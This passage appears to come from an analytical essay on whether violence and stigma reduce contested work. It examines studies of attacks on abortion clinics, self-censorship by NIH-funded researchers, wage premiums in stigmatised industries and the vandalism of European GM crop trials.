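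They took the numbers of providers and abortions from surveys by the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that tries to contact every known provider. They took monthly births, counted by where the mother lived, from official records. This matters because a woman who travels to another county for an abortion is missing from her own county's abortion count but doesn't add to its births. They also looked for increases in abortions within 50 miles of an attack, the distance within which about three-quarters of abortions took place in 1992.

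### What happened in the attacked counties

After an attack, the number of providers relative to the population fell by 6 to 9 per cent and the abortion rate by 8 to 9 per cent. Both remained lower for years. Abortions fell by about a tenth at clinics and doctors' offices but did not clearly change at hospitals.

Clinics that performed between 400 and 999 abortions a year suffered most, and their number fell by about a third. The number of larger clinics hardly changed. Jacobson and Royer suggest that the largest, which often belonged to national chains, could afford repairs and guards. Similarly, the family-run British breeders closed, while Huntingdon, which had investors, survived.

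Physical damage explains only part of the fall in abortions. Attacked counties had eight providers on average, so closing one clinic should not have reduced abortions much unless the others were full. More expensive damage also did not lead to larger falls. Fear probably kept some patients or doctors away from clinics that had not been attacked.

Murders seem to have had far larger local effects. The number of providers outside hospitals fell by more than 75 per cent in counties where someone had murdered or tried to murder a provider. Small clinics accounted for much of this fall, although the killers had targeted busy ones. But the estimate rests on only three attacks, and the matching estimate of the fall in abortions is so imprecise that it doesn't quite rule out zero.

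### Where the abortions went

Abortions outside hospitals fell by 3.85 per 1,000 women in counties where clinics were attacked and rose by 2.47 in the surrounding ones. Jacobson and Royer adjusted the second figure for population, so the two are directly comparable. The rise offset about 64 per cent of the fall, leaving a net fall of about 1.4 abortions per 1,000 women, or roughly 4 per cent of the rate before the attacks.

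| Measure | Loss in attacked counties | Amount offset | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions outside hospitals | 3.85 per 1,000 women | 2.47 within 50 miles | 0.64 |
| All abortions | 3.48 per 1,000 women | 1.90 within 50 miles | 0.55 |
| Abortions that did not become births | 45,650 to 69,760 in the first year | All but 5,694 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The second row adds the estimates for hospitals, which are imprecise, but the first row is uncertain too. The increase in the surrounding counties could plausibly have been anything from 0.1 to 4.9 per 1,000, so the offset could have been almost nothing or more than 1. Jacobson and Royer stress that they can't rule out a full offset, but their figures for the surrounding counties, taken alone, barely rule out no offset.

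Births are therefore the better evidence. In attacked counties, births rose by about 1 per cent between seven and eleven months after the violence, then returned to normal. Jacobson and Royer calculate that this came to 5,694 extra births, or 8 to 13 per cent of the abortions missing from those counties in the first year. Their arithmetic contains small errors, because the inputs they list give 5,964 births and a lower limit of about 42,900 missing abortions, which would make the share 9 to 14 per cent.

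The offset in the third row is higher than in the other two partly because it includes women who travelled more than 50 miles. It may also be too high, because some women might have avoided pregnancy after hearing of an attack, some pregnancies would have ended in miscarriage, and frightened clinic staff may have reported fewer abortions than they performed. The true offset in the first year was probably between 0.6 and 0.9.

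The share of missing abortions that took place elsewhere was probably higher later on. Abortions in the attacked counties stayed low for years, but the rise in births did not last. A drop in pregnancies could explain this only if it happened to match the drop in abortions almost exactly, so women more likely kept going elsewhere. The attacks still placed burdens on them, including longer journeys and fear.

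### Ruling out other causes

An attack might coincide with a change in local opinion that would have reduced abortions anyway. To account for this, Jacobson and Royer controlled for incomes, employment, state abortion laws and each county's own trend. They repeated the analysis using only counties with similar chances of being attacked, and then only counties that were attacked at some point. They also shortened the period studied from 15 years on either side of each attack to seven. Most of the estimates became somewhat smaller, but abortions outside hospitals still fell by about 7 to 10 per cent.

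The timing of the births is more convincing than any of these checks. A gradual shift in opinion can't easily explain a rise that begins seven months after an attack and ends five months later.

Their check of newspaper headlines is weaker. They found no increase in local articles about abortion before an attack, but they could find newspapers for only 59 of the 150 attacked counties, and only ten of those papers had complete coverage for a year before and after the attack. Attacks were also more likely in regions where support for abortion services was stronger. If abortions would otherwise have risen in those places, the study understates how many abortions the violence prevented.

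### Inelastic demand

Jacobson and Royer conclude that violence can do little to reduce a service if demand is inelastic and customers have a close substitute. Demand is inelastic when people go on buying nearly as much of something after it becomes more expensive, harder to reach or more frightening to obtain. An abortion at another clinic is a close substitute if the woman can get there.

Their results fit this explanation. Births did not rise after attacks in the quarter of counties with the most providers per resident, where neighbouring counties were also well supplied. In the other counties, births rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent for a few months. Laws requiring a parent's involvement in a teenager's abortion had a similar effect. They typically reduced abortions within the state by 15 to 25 per cent, while births rose only slightly, if at all.

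Jacobson and Royer also cite a study of about 300 women whom protesters approached outside a clinic in Buffalo, New York. Many were upset, but none changed her decision. The study left out women who stayed at home because they expected protesters, and these women were the most likely to have changed their minds.

A much larger test began in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* and many states banned abortion. The *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* from the National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, counts more than 60 facilities that closed in 2023 and at least 11 in 2024. It also says that nearly one patient in five travelled to another state in 2023, twice the share in 2020. Yet the national number of abortions has stayed essentially the same, according to *I am putting my fear on them subconsciously*, a study of contraceptive care under the bans. So even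 statewide bans mostly moved abortions elsewhere, though support for women who managed their own abortions also helped keep the number up.

### Doctors, nurses and the national decline

Jacobson and Royer's method can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If a murder in Florida discouraged medical students across the country from learning to perform abortions, attacked and unattacked counties would lose future doctors equally, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. Jacobson and Royer acknowledge this limit and leave the national effect to later research.

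The loss could be large, because the number of providers fell. *How hatred of abortion providers is propagated in social media* reports that the number of abortion facilities in the United States fell 45 per cent, from 2,908 in 1982 to 1,587 in 2017. By 2022 only 24 per cent of obstetricians and gynaecologists provided abortions. The article cites harassment and violence as one reason for the decline in access.

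Jacobson and Royer's estimates suggest that the direct local effect of the attacks was small compared with the national fall of 1,321 providers. Multiplying the fall in the provider rate by the average population of the 140 attacked counties in their analysis gives a loss of roughly 90 to 130 providers, before subtracting any gains nearby. Fear that spread across the country could explain the other nine-tenths of the national fall, but so could new laws, mergers or falling demand.

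Medoff (2015), in *The Impact of Antiabortion Criminal Activities and State Abortion Policies*, found a much stronger relationship. A 10 per cent increase in the likelihood of violence was associated with 5.6 per cent fewer providers per woman, and the same increase in harassment with 3.7 per cent fewer. However, Medoff's data on violence came from a single survey in 2000, and comparing places at one time risks confusing the effects of violence with other differences between them. Jacobson and Royer designed their study to avoid this problem. Medoff also counted providers rather than abortions, so even a correct estimate wouldn't show how many patients went elsewhere.

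Surveys show that some staff leave. In 2005, a year with little violence, 23 per cent of American facilities reported that at least one employee had resigned because of violence, harassment or intimidation. Relias Media's *Privacy Breaches and Reputation Terrorism Plague Abortion Providers* describes a later survey in which 35 per cent of 321 current and former providers reported harassment. Neither figure shows whether the clinics found replacements.

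Canadian evidence suggests that rural areas have more trouble keeping abortion staff than cities do. In *Barriers to Rural Induced Abortion Services in Canada*, a survey in British Columbia, 7 of 22 rural providers said that doctors or nurses in their community had resigned because of harassment or stigma. No urban provider reported such resignations, although only urban providers reported anonymous threats, vandalism and trespassing at home. Urban providers described supportive workplaces, but in nearly half the rural communities some nurses or anaesthetists refused to take part in abortions. The numbers are small, but colleagues' attitudes may have contributed more to the resignations than threats from strangers did.

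### The clinic access law

The violence also led Congress to pass the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act in 1994. The Act makes it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to interfere with people who provide or seek reproductive health care. It also covers places of worship and anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Before the Act, people who blockaded a clinic often faced only a small fine for trespass.

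The National Abortion Federation says that violence fell by 30 per cent after the Act. The Act may have helped, but attacks had already peaked in 1992 and peaked again in 1998, so the timing is weak evidence. Jacobson and Royer's method can't show whether the Act reduced violence, because it took effect in every county at once.

Enforcement has since changed sharply. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 activists convicted under the Act. His administration said it would bring abortion-related cases only in extraordinary circumstances, such as those involving a death or serious property damage. In April 2026 the Justice Department accused its predecessors under President Biden of bias, reporting that they had sought sentences averaging 26.8 months for opponents of abortion and 12.3 months for violent supporters of abortion rights. Those averages are hard to interpret without comparing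 the offences.

Supporters of the change also point to who was charged. The Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed push to repeal FACE Act gains steam post-Dobbs* quotes Chip Roy, the sponsor of a repeal bill, as saying that only 8 per cent of federal charges under the Act between 2021 and 2024 were against supporters of abortion rights, despite nearly 100 attacks on pregnancy centres. Mary Gay Scanlon, a Democratic opponent of repeal, replied that abortion providers face more threats and violence (House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Subcommittee Ranking Member Scanlon's Opening Statement*, 2026). Settling the dispute would require knowing how many attacks of each kind investigators could have solved.

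The department has dismissed at least four people over earlier cases, according to NHPR's *Justice Department says Biden DOJ weaponized law to go after anti-abortion activists* (2026). One fired prosecutor sued in August (CBS News, 2026, *Former federal prosecutor fired over FACE Act case sues DOJ*). A House committee approved Roy's bill by 13 votes to 10 in June 2025, but the Act is still in use. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed a government suit under the Act against pro-Palestinian protesters but allowed the government to try again (Singh, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*).

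State law still applies to attacks on clinics. KIRO 7's *Bellevue arson suspect charged, accused of setting Planned Parenthood clinic on fire* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Washington State charged a man with second-degree arson in September.

### Incidents in 2024 and 2025

The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* shows increases in several serious kinds of incident, although picketing and trespassing declined.

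| Incidents reported by providers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death threats and threats of harm | 38 | 81 |
| Stalking | 19 | 40 |
| Arson | 0 | 4 |
| Blockades | 1 | 6 |
| Obstruction | 689 | 3,148 |
| Trespassing | 317 | 273 |
| Picketing | 48,583 | 24,733 |
| Harassing calls, mail and posts | 1,899 | 69,740 |

One campaign against a sex education camp at a Colorado clinic produced 65,235 of the harassing messages in 2025. The remaining 4,505 were still more than twice the 2024 total.

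Death threats doubled in 2025, but from an unusually low count in 2024. The National Abortion Federation's *2022 Violence & Disruption Statistics* (2023) recorded 200 threats in 2020, 182 in 2021 and 218 in 2022, and the federation's combined total for 2023 and 2024 implies 258 in 2023. The 81 threats in 2025 were well below the count for each year from 2020 to 2023. But many clinics have closed, not all providers belong to the federation, and exhausted staff may not report incidents, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining clinics are safer.

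The federation blames weaker enforcement of the FACE Act for the rise in blockades. Six is a small number, but the federation's explanation is plausible. Some activists who had organised invasions were in prison during 2023 and 2024, and two of those Trump pardoned were among six people arrested at a Pennsylvania clinic in July 2025. The clinic stayed open and treated every patient scheduled that day.

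Clinics have also strengthened their security. The federation assesses security at clinics and providers' homes, and in 2025 it gave 50 clinics grants for better protection. Its report describes one clear success for secondary targeting, in which activists pressured city officials and a landlord and prevented a clinic from opening in Beverly Hills. The report doesn't establish where the clinic's would-be patients went instead.

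### From patients to researchers

Abortion resembles contract testing more than it resembles Ringach's work. Women seeking abortions and Huntingdon's customers both had inelastic demand and close substitutes, whereas Ringach had no customers who could take his experiments to another laboratory.

The 0.64 offset shouldn't be applied to research, though, because it measures how often patients found another provider. A patient can travel to one in a day or two, but a scientist targeted by activists may have to move, perhaps with a family, a team and a colony of animals. Logothetis probably lost at least three years of work with monkeys. Research is therefore likely to move more slowly where it depends on a rare person or facility, and some of those people will change subject instead of moving.

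Replacing workers also depends on new people entering the field. Jacobson and Royer could not measure this part of the abortion market. A clinic in the next county can absorb patients only if it has enough doctors and nurses, and a rival laboratory can take over a project only if it can recruit someone with the right skills. A campaign could have a high offset for several years and still shrink a field later if experienced people worked until retirement and too few students replaced them.

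## Scientists on a list of disputed NIH grants

Abortion clinic staff faced both stigma and violence, so it is hard to know which drove a doctor or nurse away. In 2003 a group of American health researchers faced stigma without violence. Their grants were on a list of about 250, most of them for studies of sexual behaviour and drug use, that conservative critics called a waste of taxpayers' money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for the research, defended the grants and withdrew none, but many of the researchers changed their work anyway.

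### How the list reached the NIH

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by 212 votes to 210, according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* (2008). That October, Republicans in Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of those five grants and five others. A committee employee who should have sent the NIH the list of ten mistakenly sent a much longer one, which named 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the longer list.

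The Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the longer list. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it anyway, and the reviewers concluded that all the studies were scientifically sound.

This episode lets us distinguish the effects of stigma from those of violence, but not from those of fear of losing funding. Congress decides the NIH's budget, and after such a close vote a researcher could reasonably worry about the next grant even if the current one was safe.

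### What the researchers changed

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Kempner asked the researchers how they had responded to the controversy. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006 and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162 people whose grants were on the list or had come up in Congress, and 82 replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 | Approximate number | Share of all 162 if no non-respondent did this | Share if every non-respondent did |
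|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from applications | 51% | 42 | 26% | 75% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% | 14 | 9% | 58% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% | 6 | 4% | 53% |
| Changed career | 5% | 4 | 2% | 52% |

Researchers removed words such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange". One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Most respondents thought such changes were cosmetic.

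About a quarter of the respondents changed more than their wording. Some dropped subjects such as abortion, condom use or the sexual health of adolescents. Others kept their subject but chose less controversial people to study. One stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples. The share of respondents who eliminated entire topics is a quarter in the paper's abstract but 17 per cent in its detailed results.

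Of the four scientists who changed career, two left posts that required them to raise their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay. A third moved abroad and continued the same research, a clear but tiny case of displacement. Only the fourth left academic research altogether.

The controversy made some of the scientists more determined. About 10 per cent said it had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their research, and one called being on the list "a badge of honor". But these researchers also censored themselves, so their determination didn't make their work easier to find.

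Few of the researchers could have taken their projects to another funder. A quarter said they had become more likely to look for money elsewhere, yet all but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. They said only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted. Disguising a project was therefore often more practical than moving it. Although 71 per cent thought the controversy had created a chilling effect, only about a third thought it had reduced their own chances of NIH funding, perhaps because they expected careful wording to protect them.

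### How far to trust the figures

A response rate of 51 per cent is ordinary for a survey of professionals, but 80 people didn't reply. The last two columns of the table give the range of results their answers could have produced. Neither end of that range is plausible, since the people who didn't reply can't all have behaved alike. Even so, the survey shows that at least 9 per cent of the people targeted dropped or failed to renew a study.

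The missing answers could bias the results in either direction. Three people told Kempner they wouldn't take part because they feared someone might subpoena her data, and people that frightened had probably censored themselves. Eight others were enthusiastic about the study. The survey would exaggerate defiance if they were eager to defend their research, or the damage if they were eager to complain.

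In the NIH survey, 24 per cent of scientists dropped or reframed studies, far above the share who changed their research in *Nature*'s 2011 poll. Everyone in the NIH survey had been a target, so the difference doesn't show that stigma is more effective than threats.

The survey also had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. Some of the same changes could have come from other policies of the time, such as a rule that stopped federally funded HIV researchers from working with organisations thought to help sex workers. The survey counted only changes that respondents attributed to the controversy, but they were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier.

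### Why nobody could count the lost research

Kempner points out that searching the NIH's public database for grants on sexual behaviour before and after 2003 would not be a reliable check on the survey, because the researchers had changed the wording of their grants as a precaution. The search would miss a study of sex workers if its grant now described them as "women at risk", even though the research was still going on.

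The error could be large. Suppose 100 grants mention a disputed subject, and researchers then abandon 17 of them and remove the words that identify the subject from half of the other 83. A search for those words would find about 41 grants, an apparent fall of 59 per cent, which is more than three times the real fall of 17 per cent. Someone who knew about the rewording might make the opposite mistake and assume that all the missing grants had continued with different wording.

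Most of the researchers thought the Traditional Values Coalition had used a keyword search of the same database to compile its list. Their rewording therefore made it harder for the coalition to compile another. It also made the grants harder to find for other scientists and for anyone with a legitimate question about how the NIH spends public money.

Researchers said that NIH officials often recommended the rewording, and one said the advice could amount to proposing a different project. Raynard Kington, the agency's acting director, told Scientific American, "We have not encouraged them to change their wording," and said that the NIH's support for research on sex, drugs and AIDS had not changed. Both accounts could be true if individual officials gave advice that the agency had not approved. But outsiders would have had trouble verifying Kington's claim about funding, because they would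 have had to rely on the reworded descriptions.

Published papers might be a better guide than grant titles, since a researcher can hardly report results from a study of sex workers without mentioning sex workers. Following the same scientists over several years, whatever words they used, would also help.

### Disputed words since 2024

The same problem has returned on a larger scale. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that words identified in the news as politically sensitive, including "gender", "racism" and "disability", became 25 per cent less common in newly awarded NIH grants between January 2024 and June 2025. The analysis covered 17,701 grants.

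The researchers then compared the descriptions of 1,967 grants with those from the year before. Sensitive words had disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Because the grants were still running, this is good evidence of rewording, though some of the projects may also have changed. The comparison covered only surviving grants, so it can't show how much research ended.

CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports that the government terminated 2,291 NIH grants in 2025, which removed about $2.5 billion. In 2026 the agency began requiring a text review to find a grant "clean" before it released the money, according to Government Executive (2026). Researchers who deleted a word in 2003 were guarding against trouble that might never come, but a word can now hold up funding, so the recent changes can't be attributed to stigma alone.

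Critics of the research can't tell how much of it has disappeared either. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* covers similar changes at the National Science Foundation, another federal funder. An analyst named Rasmussen, who considers much of this research ideologically tilted, says in the article that applicants may have removed the DEI language while pursuing the same ideas. Rasmussen plans to follow individual scientists to find out.

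### What harassed scientists do

More recent surveys cover a wider range of pressure. For *Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (2024), Peetz, Murray and colleagues e-mailed scientists who had published on climate, food and plants, or astronomy. Of the 2,086 who answered the main questions, 41 per cent had experienced some form of intimidation in the previous five years. Fewer than 3 per cent of those who received the invitation took part, and the researchers warn that the 41 per cent figure can't be applied to scientists in general. Their definition of intimidation also included bullying by colleagues and threats to cut a budget for reasons other than scientific merit, so much of what they counted had nothing to do with outside campaigners.

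The survey is more useful for what people did afterwards. Peetz, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *The Advancement of Knowledge amidst Exit, Voice and Silence Responses*, report that 23 per cent spoke less about their research after the most serious incident, while 20 per cent spoke more. Some left their field, their job or the sector. Whether a scientist spoke more or less seemed to depend on how the incident affected their self-confidence and whether senior managers supported them. Only 39 per cent of those who had turned to senior managers for help found them supportive. Ringach and Logothetis had complained of the same lack of support.

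Scientists who censor themselves may do so only temporarily. People interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* described some colleagues who had withdrawn completely from contested research and others who had only turned down certain media requests. They rarely described the self-censorship as total or permanent, and several knew of scientists who had later returned to public debate. Researchers who survey scientists soon after an attack could therefore mistake a temporary withdrawal for a permanent one.

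In *The Professional Costs of Speech Sanctioning Events*, Gulati and Palladini (2023) measured academics' output instead of asking them about it. They compared American academics who had faced a public backlash over something they said with similar scholars, before and after the controversy. The targeted academics went on to publish 20 per cent fewer papers. Citations of their earlier work fell by 4.8 per cent, mainly because scholars close to them cited them less.

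This is stronger evidence of lost work than the surveys, because it doesn't depend on memory or on who chose to reply. But it concerns individuals, and colleagues may have written some of the missing papers. It also doesn't separate the effect of shame from that of any time lost to disciplinary inquiries. The fall probably doesn't reflect a change of mind. FIRE (2025), a free-speech campaign group, surveyed 209 of more than 600 academics whom critics had targeted and reports that they rarely regretted their ideas or what they had said.

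### Pay in disreputable industries

None of these studies covers people who avoided a subject from the start. If stigma discourages enough of them, employers will probably have to pay more to fill the same jobs. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776 about opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable. He predicted that if opinion changed, more people would apply and pay would fall.

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of industries and compared the ratings with wages there. After allowing for differences such as workers' age and experience, they found that an industry rated one standard deviation less moral, a typical difference between industries, paid 7 to 15 per cent more.

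Something else about those industries might explain the higher pay, so the researchers also created small labour markets in a laboratory. Some participants competed for harmless work. Others competed to give a client dishonest advice that would probably lose the client money and deprive a charity of the price of a child's malaria treatment. The dishonest work paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round, nearly double the wage that the harmless work was approaching. More than a fifth of the participants who had behaved honestly in an earlier test never applied for the dishonest work at any wage.

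Novak and Bilinski (2018) found in *Social stigma and executive compensation* that executives at American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned about $279,000 a year more than other executives, or 24 per cent of average pay. The premium was largest in tobacco. It also rose at arms companies after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, which suggests that public disapproval was at least part of the cause. These executives had a harder time finding another job, so some of the extra pay may compensate them for having fewer career options. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found higher pay for managers in tobacco, alcohol and gambling.

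The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors*, Osiichuk (2022) found no pay premium and no career damage for executives and directors at listed tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies in 21 European Union countries. Osiichuk cites polls suggesting that Europeans have no overwhelming aversion to these industries. If so, the companies may have had little stigma to compensate for.

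### Whether higher pay slows the work

A company that pays a premium to fill a job has still filled it, so whether the work slows depends on what the employer can afford. A cigarette maker that pays five executives an extra $279,000 each spends about $1.4 million more a year, which would be a minor expense for a large, profitable company. An AI company with rich investors could also absorb a premium. But a university laboratory with a fixed grant of $1 million for salaries can hire ten people at $100,000 and only nine at $110,000.

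The laboratory markets produced both results. In one experiment, where each simulated employer had a maximum wage, employers filled all six jobs when the work was harmless but fewer than four on average when it was dishonest. A later experiment fixed the number of jobs at four and used simulated workers to fill any that people refused. Pay for the immoral work was again higher, but the amount of work couldn't fall. Novak and Bilinski measured pay and careers rather than production, so their study can't show which result is closer to what happened in tobacco.

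Stigma could also change who does the work. In both experiments, the people who cared least about acting dishonestly were more likely to take the immoral jobs. If the same happened in a dangerous field, the work could become riskier even as less of it was done. However, in the later experiment, workers in immoral jobs could give up a little pay to reduce the harm they did, and workers in beneficial jobs could do the same to increase the good. Those in immoral jobs gave up pay more often. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that these workers may have been more willing to give up pay because they earned more, or because they wanted to make amends for taking the job.

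## Destroyed field trials of genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops have genes that scientists inserted or altered in a laboratory. Before a company can sell a GM crop for planting in Europe, it must grow the crop outdoors in small trials to see how it performs and whether it harms people or the environment. Plant scientists can't disguise these trials the way a health researcher can take a sensitive word out of a grant application. A trial stays in one place until harvest, and the authorities often publish its location, so a few people can ruin a season's research in one night.

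### How many trials activists destroyed

French activists began attacking trials of genetically modified crops in June 1997, starting with a rapeseed trial run by Monsanto, an American seed company. In 1999 they also attacked experiments at public institutes, including one with rice in a greenhouse. Kuntz (2014) argues in *The GMO case in France* that the authorities made such attacks easier. In 2001 a Paris court told the agriculture ministry to list the municipalities that had hosted trials, and the government then routinely published trial locations. Kuntz is a plant scientist in a French public laboratory and a fierce critic of the activists, so his explanations call for more caution than his dates.

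In 2010 Kuntz listed more than 70 attacks on academic and government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, and he followed the list with a survey article in 2012. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, summarised the list in *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) and reported that most of the attacks hit trials designed to assess safety. More than 100 European trials had been destroyed by 2010, according to Cell Press's *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013).

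Most trials survived. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) counts 2,244 notifications between 1991 and 2007. A notification is an application to run a trial, often in several fields, so activists probably destroyed fewer than one trial in twenty. The risk was far higher in France, where they destroyed 19 of the 56 trials planted in 2003, according to a European Commission staff paper (2007).

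Activists mainly attacked plants, but some scientists also faced threats. Roland Douce, who coordinated a favourable report on GM plants for the French Academy of Sciences in 2002, received intimidating letters and a death threat.

### The price of protection

The best figures on security come from Switzerland, where scientists tested mildew-resistant wheat at two sites between 2008 and 2010. In June 2008 more than 30 masked activists threatened researchers at Reckenholz, near Zurich, and destroyed about 30 per cent of the experimental plants. The organisers then added a second fence and round-the-clock guards.

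Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues calculated the extra costs of the Swiss trials in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials* (2011). For every euro spent on research, the trials cost another 78 cents for security, 31 cents for biosafety measures such as nets to keep birds out, and 17 cents for government supervision, a total of €1.26.

Protection cost even more at Rothamsted, an English research institute. In March 2012, it planted wheat modified to repel aphids. A protest group called Take the Flour Back threatened to rip up the wheat, and one man climbed the fence and damaged some of it. Up to 500 police officers, backed by a court order, kept the other protesters out (Farmers Weekly's *GM wheat field trial fails to deter aphids*).

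| Trial | Research | Security | Security per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss wheat, 2008–2010 | €1.00 | €0.78 | 0.78 |
| Rothamsted, as planned in March 2012 | £800,000 | £120,000 | 0.15 |
| Rothamsted, final cost without the fence | £732,000 | £1,794,439 | 2.45 |
| Rothamsted, final cost with the fence | £732,000 | £2,238,439 | 3.06 |

The planned figures come from *GM wheat trial begins amid high security* and the final ones from *9 questions about the GM wheat trial answered*, both in Farmers Weekly. The final ratios are too high for this trial alone, because the fence and extra security also protected other experiments at Rothamsted, but they leave out the cost of the police. Even the Swiss ratio is far above Huntingdon's, which was under 1 per cent of revenue.

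Taxpayers paid most of these bills. A government research council funded everything at Rothamsted, and the extra £1.79 million it spent could have paid for two more research projects of the same size. In Switzerland, the national science foundation first set aside €730,000 for security and coordination, and a government department added €1.46 million after the attack. If the Swiss scientists had needed to pay for security from a fixed budget of €1 million, about €560,000 would have been left for research.

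The spending kept the experiments going. Vandals twice tried to spray herbicide over the fences at the second Swiss site, but the wheat survived. Scientific American reported that the modified wheat at Rothamsted repelled no more aphids than ordinary wheat. If the protesters had destroyed that trial, they would have prevented a result that critics of GM crops could use.

Bernauer and colleagues thought further Swiss trials unlikely unless scientists could share a protected site. The government opened one at Reckenholz in March 2014, with an expected budget of €600,000 a year, and stopped paying for protection out of research funds. Agroscope's *Protected Site*, an account by the public institute that runs it, reports that four projects used the site at the same time between 2017 and 2020. If spending matched the budget, that was about €150,000 per project each year, while a six-month trial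 under the old arrangements cost about €365,000. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but sharing fences and guards saves money. However, scientists using the site can test a crop in only one area's soil and weather.

### Why European trials declined

| Year | EU notifications | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | Peak, and the first French attacks |
| 2001 | 61 | EU governments are blocking new approvals |
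| 2002 | 56 | Lowest point of the period to 2007 |
| 2007 | 111 | Three years after the block ended |
| 2012 | 41 | Applications reported by July |

The 2001 figure covers only plants and comes from Lheureux and Menrad (2004), *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*. The 2012 figure comes from *Fewer GM crop trials in Europe* (2012) on GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops. The other figures come from the European Commission's 2008 study. American trials declined less sharply, from a peak of 1,141 permits and notifications in 2002 to 867 in 2007, though an American notification covers one year and a European one can cover several.

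Vandalism began just as GM crops were facing other setbacks in Europe. The first American GM soya arrived during the panic over "mad cow" disease, and many consumers rejected it. Carrefour, a French supermarket chain, promoted food free of GM ingredients. In June 1999 a group of EU governments agreed to block new approvals for sale. Scientists could still apply to run trials, but companies had less reason to test crops they couldn't sell.

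Lheureux and Menrad attribute the 76 per cent fall in notifications between 1998 and 2001 mainly to the block on approvals. Companies and research institutions surveyed at the time gave the unclear legal situation as a reason for cancelling projects, and two-thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one (GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a copy of a *Nature Biotechnology* report). Jörg Romeis, a scientist at Reckenholz, and his colleagues considered vandalism and its costs a major factor in the longer decline. They were arguing for protected sites like their own, so they had a reason to emphasize vandalism.

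The recovery after 2004 is evidence for the legal explanation, because notifications doubled between 2002 and 2007 even though activists kept destroying trials. About 31 of the 111 notifications in 2007 came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, but without them the number had still risen by more than 40 per cent.

A comparison between countries also helps. It covers 1991 to 2001 and roughly the five years after new EU rules took effect in October 2002.

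| Country | Notifications, 1991–2001 | Notifications, late 2002–2007 | Share of EU total | On Kuntz's 2010 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than 500 | 73 | 30% → 17% | Yes |
| Italy | 272 | 6 | 16% → 1% | No |
| Britain | 209 | 6 | 12% → 1% | Yes |
| Spain | 180 | 162 | 11% → 38% | No |

Italy lost nearly all its trials, although it wasn't among the four countries on Kuntz's list. Its government had imposed what *The history of GM crops in Italy* calls a de facto ban, which lasted two decades. France suffered heavy vandalism but still had more notifications than any country except Spain. So a government could end nearly all trials without vandalism, and trials could continue in a country where vandals had destroyed a third of them in one year.

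Spain's share is somewhat inflated because the country requires a new notification every year. Multiplying trial sites by years corrects for this, and Spain still leads France by 3,297 site-years to 1,701. Spain also grew GM maize commercially, so companies had a market there. Freedom from vandalism alone wasn't enough to attract trials. Every Swedish trial in the Commission's 2007 paper was completed, yet Sweden had received only 18 of the 245 applications.

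These comparisons can't show exactly how much vandalism was to blame, because activists and governments influenced each other. In 2005 a French parliamentary report recommended allowing no new trials that year, which Kuntz describes as an attempt to placate opponents. Bernauer and colleagues faced the same problem with the Swiss costs. The law required officials to publish each trial's location, which made attacks easier and so increased the need for guards. Public concern had helped produce some of the biosafety rules.

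France's last trial, an experiment with GM poplars, ended in July 2013 because of government inaction rather than activists. INRA, the national institute for agricultural research, had asked to extend it, and the agriculture minister did not reply.

### Where companies and trials went

Some trials moved within Europe. Besides Spain, companies turned to new EU members, and Romania received 14 notifications in 2007, the year it joined.

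Others left the continent. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant research division to the United States, blaming opposition "from the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", according to GMWatch's *Biotech's 10 Biggest PR Disasters of 2012* (2012). That explanation doesn't mention vandals, though Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* describes the destruction of trials as part of the hostile climate BASF was leaving. Inf'OGM reported that Limagrain, a French seed company, had 40 per cent of its staff abroad and that its research affiliate took part in about a hundred American trials. Seed companies also expand abroad to reach customers, so not all of that work would otherwise have been in France.

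Nobody has matched cancelled European trials with new ones elsewhere, so we can't calculate how much of the lost research was replaced. Trials elsewhere would also be imperfect substitutes, because a trial in Kansas can show whether a gene works outdoors, but not how the plant will affect insects in a French field. The technology could therefore advance in America while Europeans learned less about its effects at home.

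### Whether public researchers gave up first

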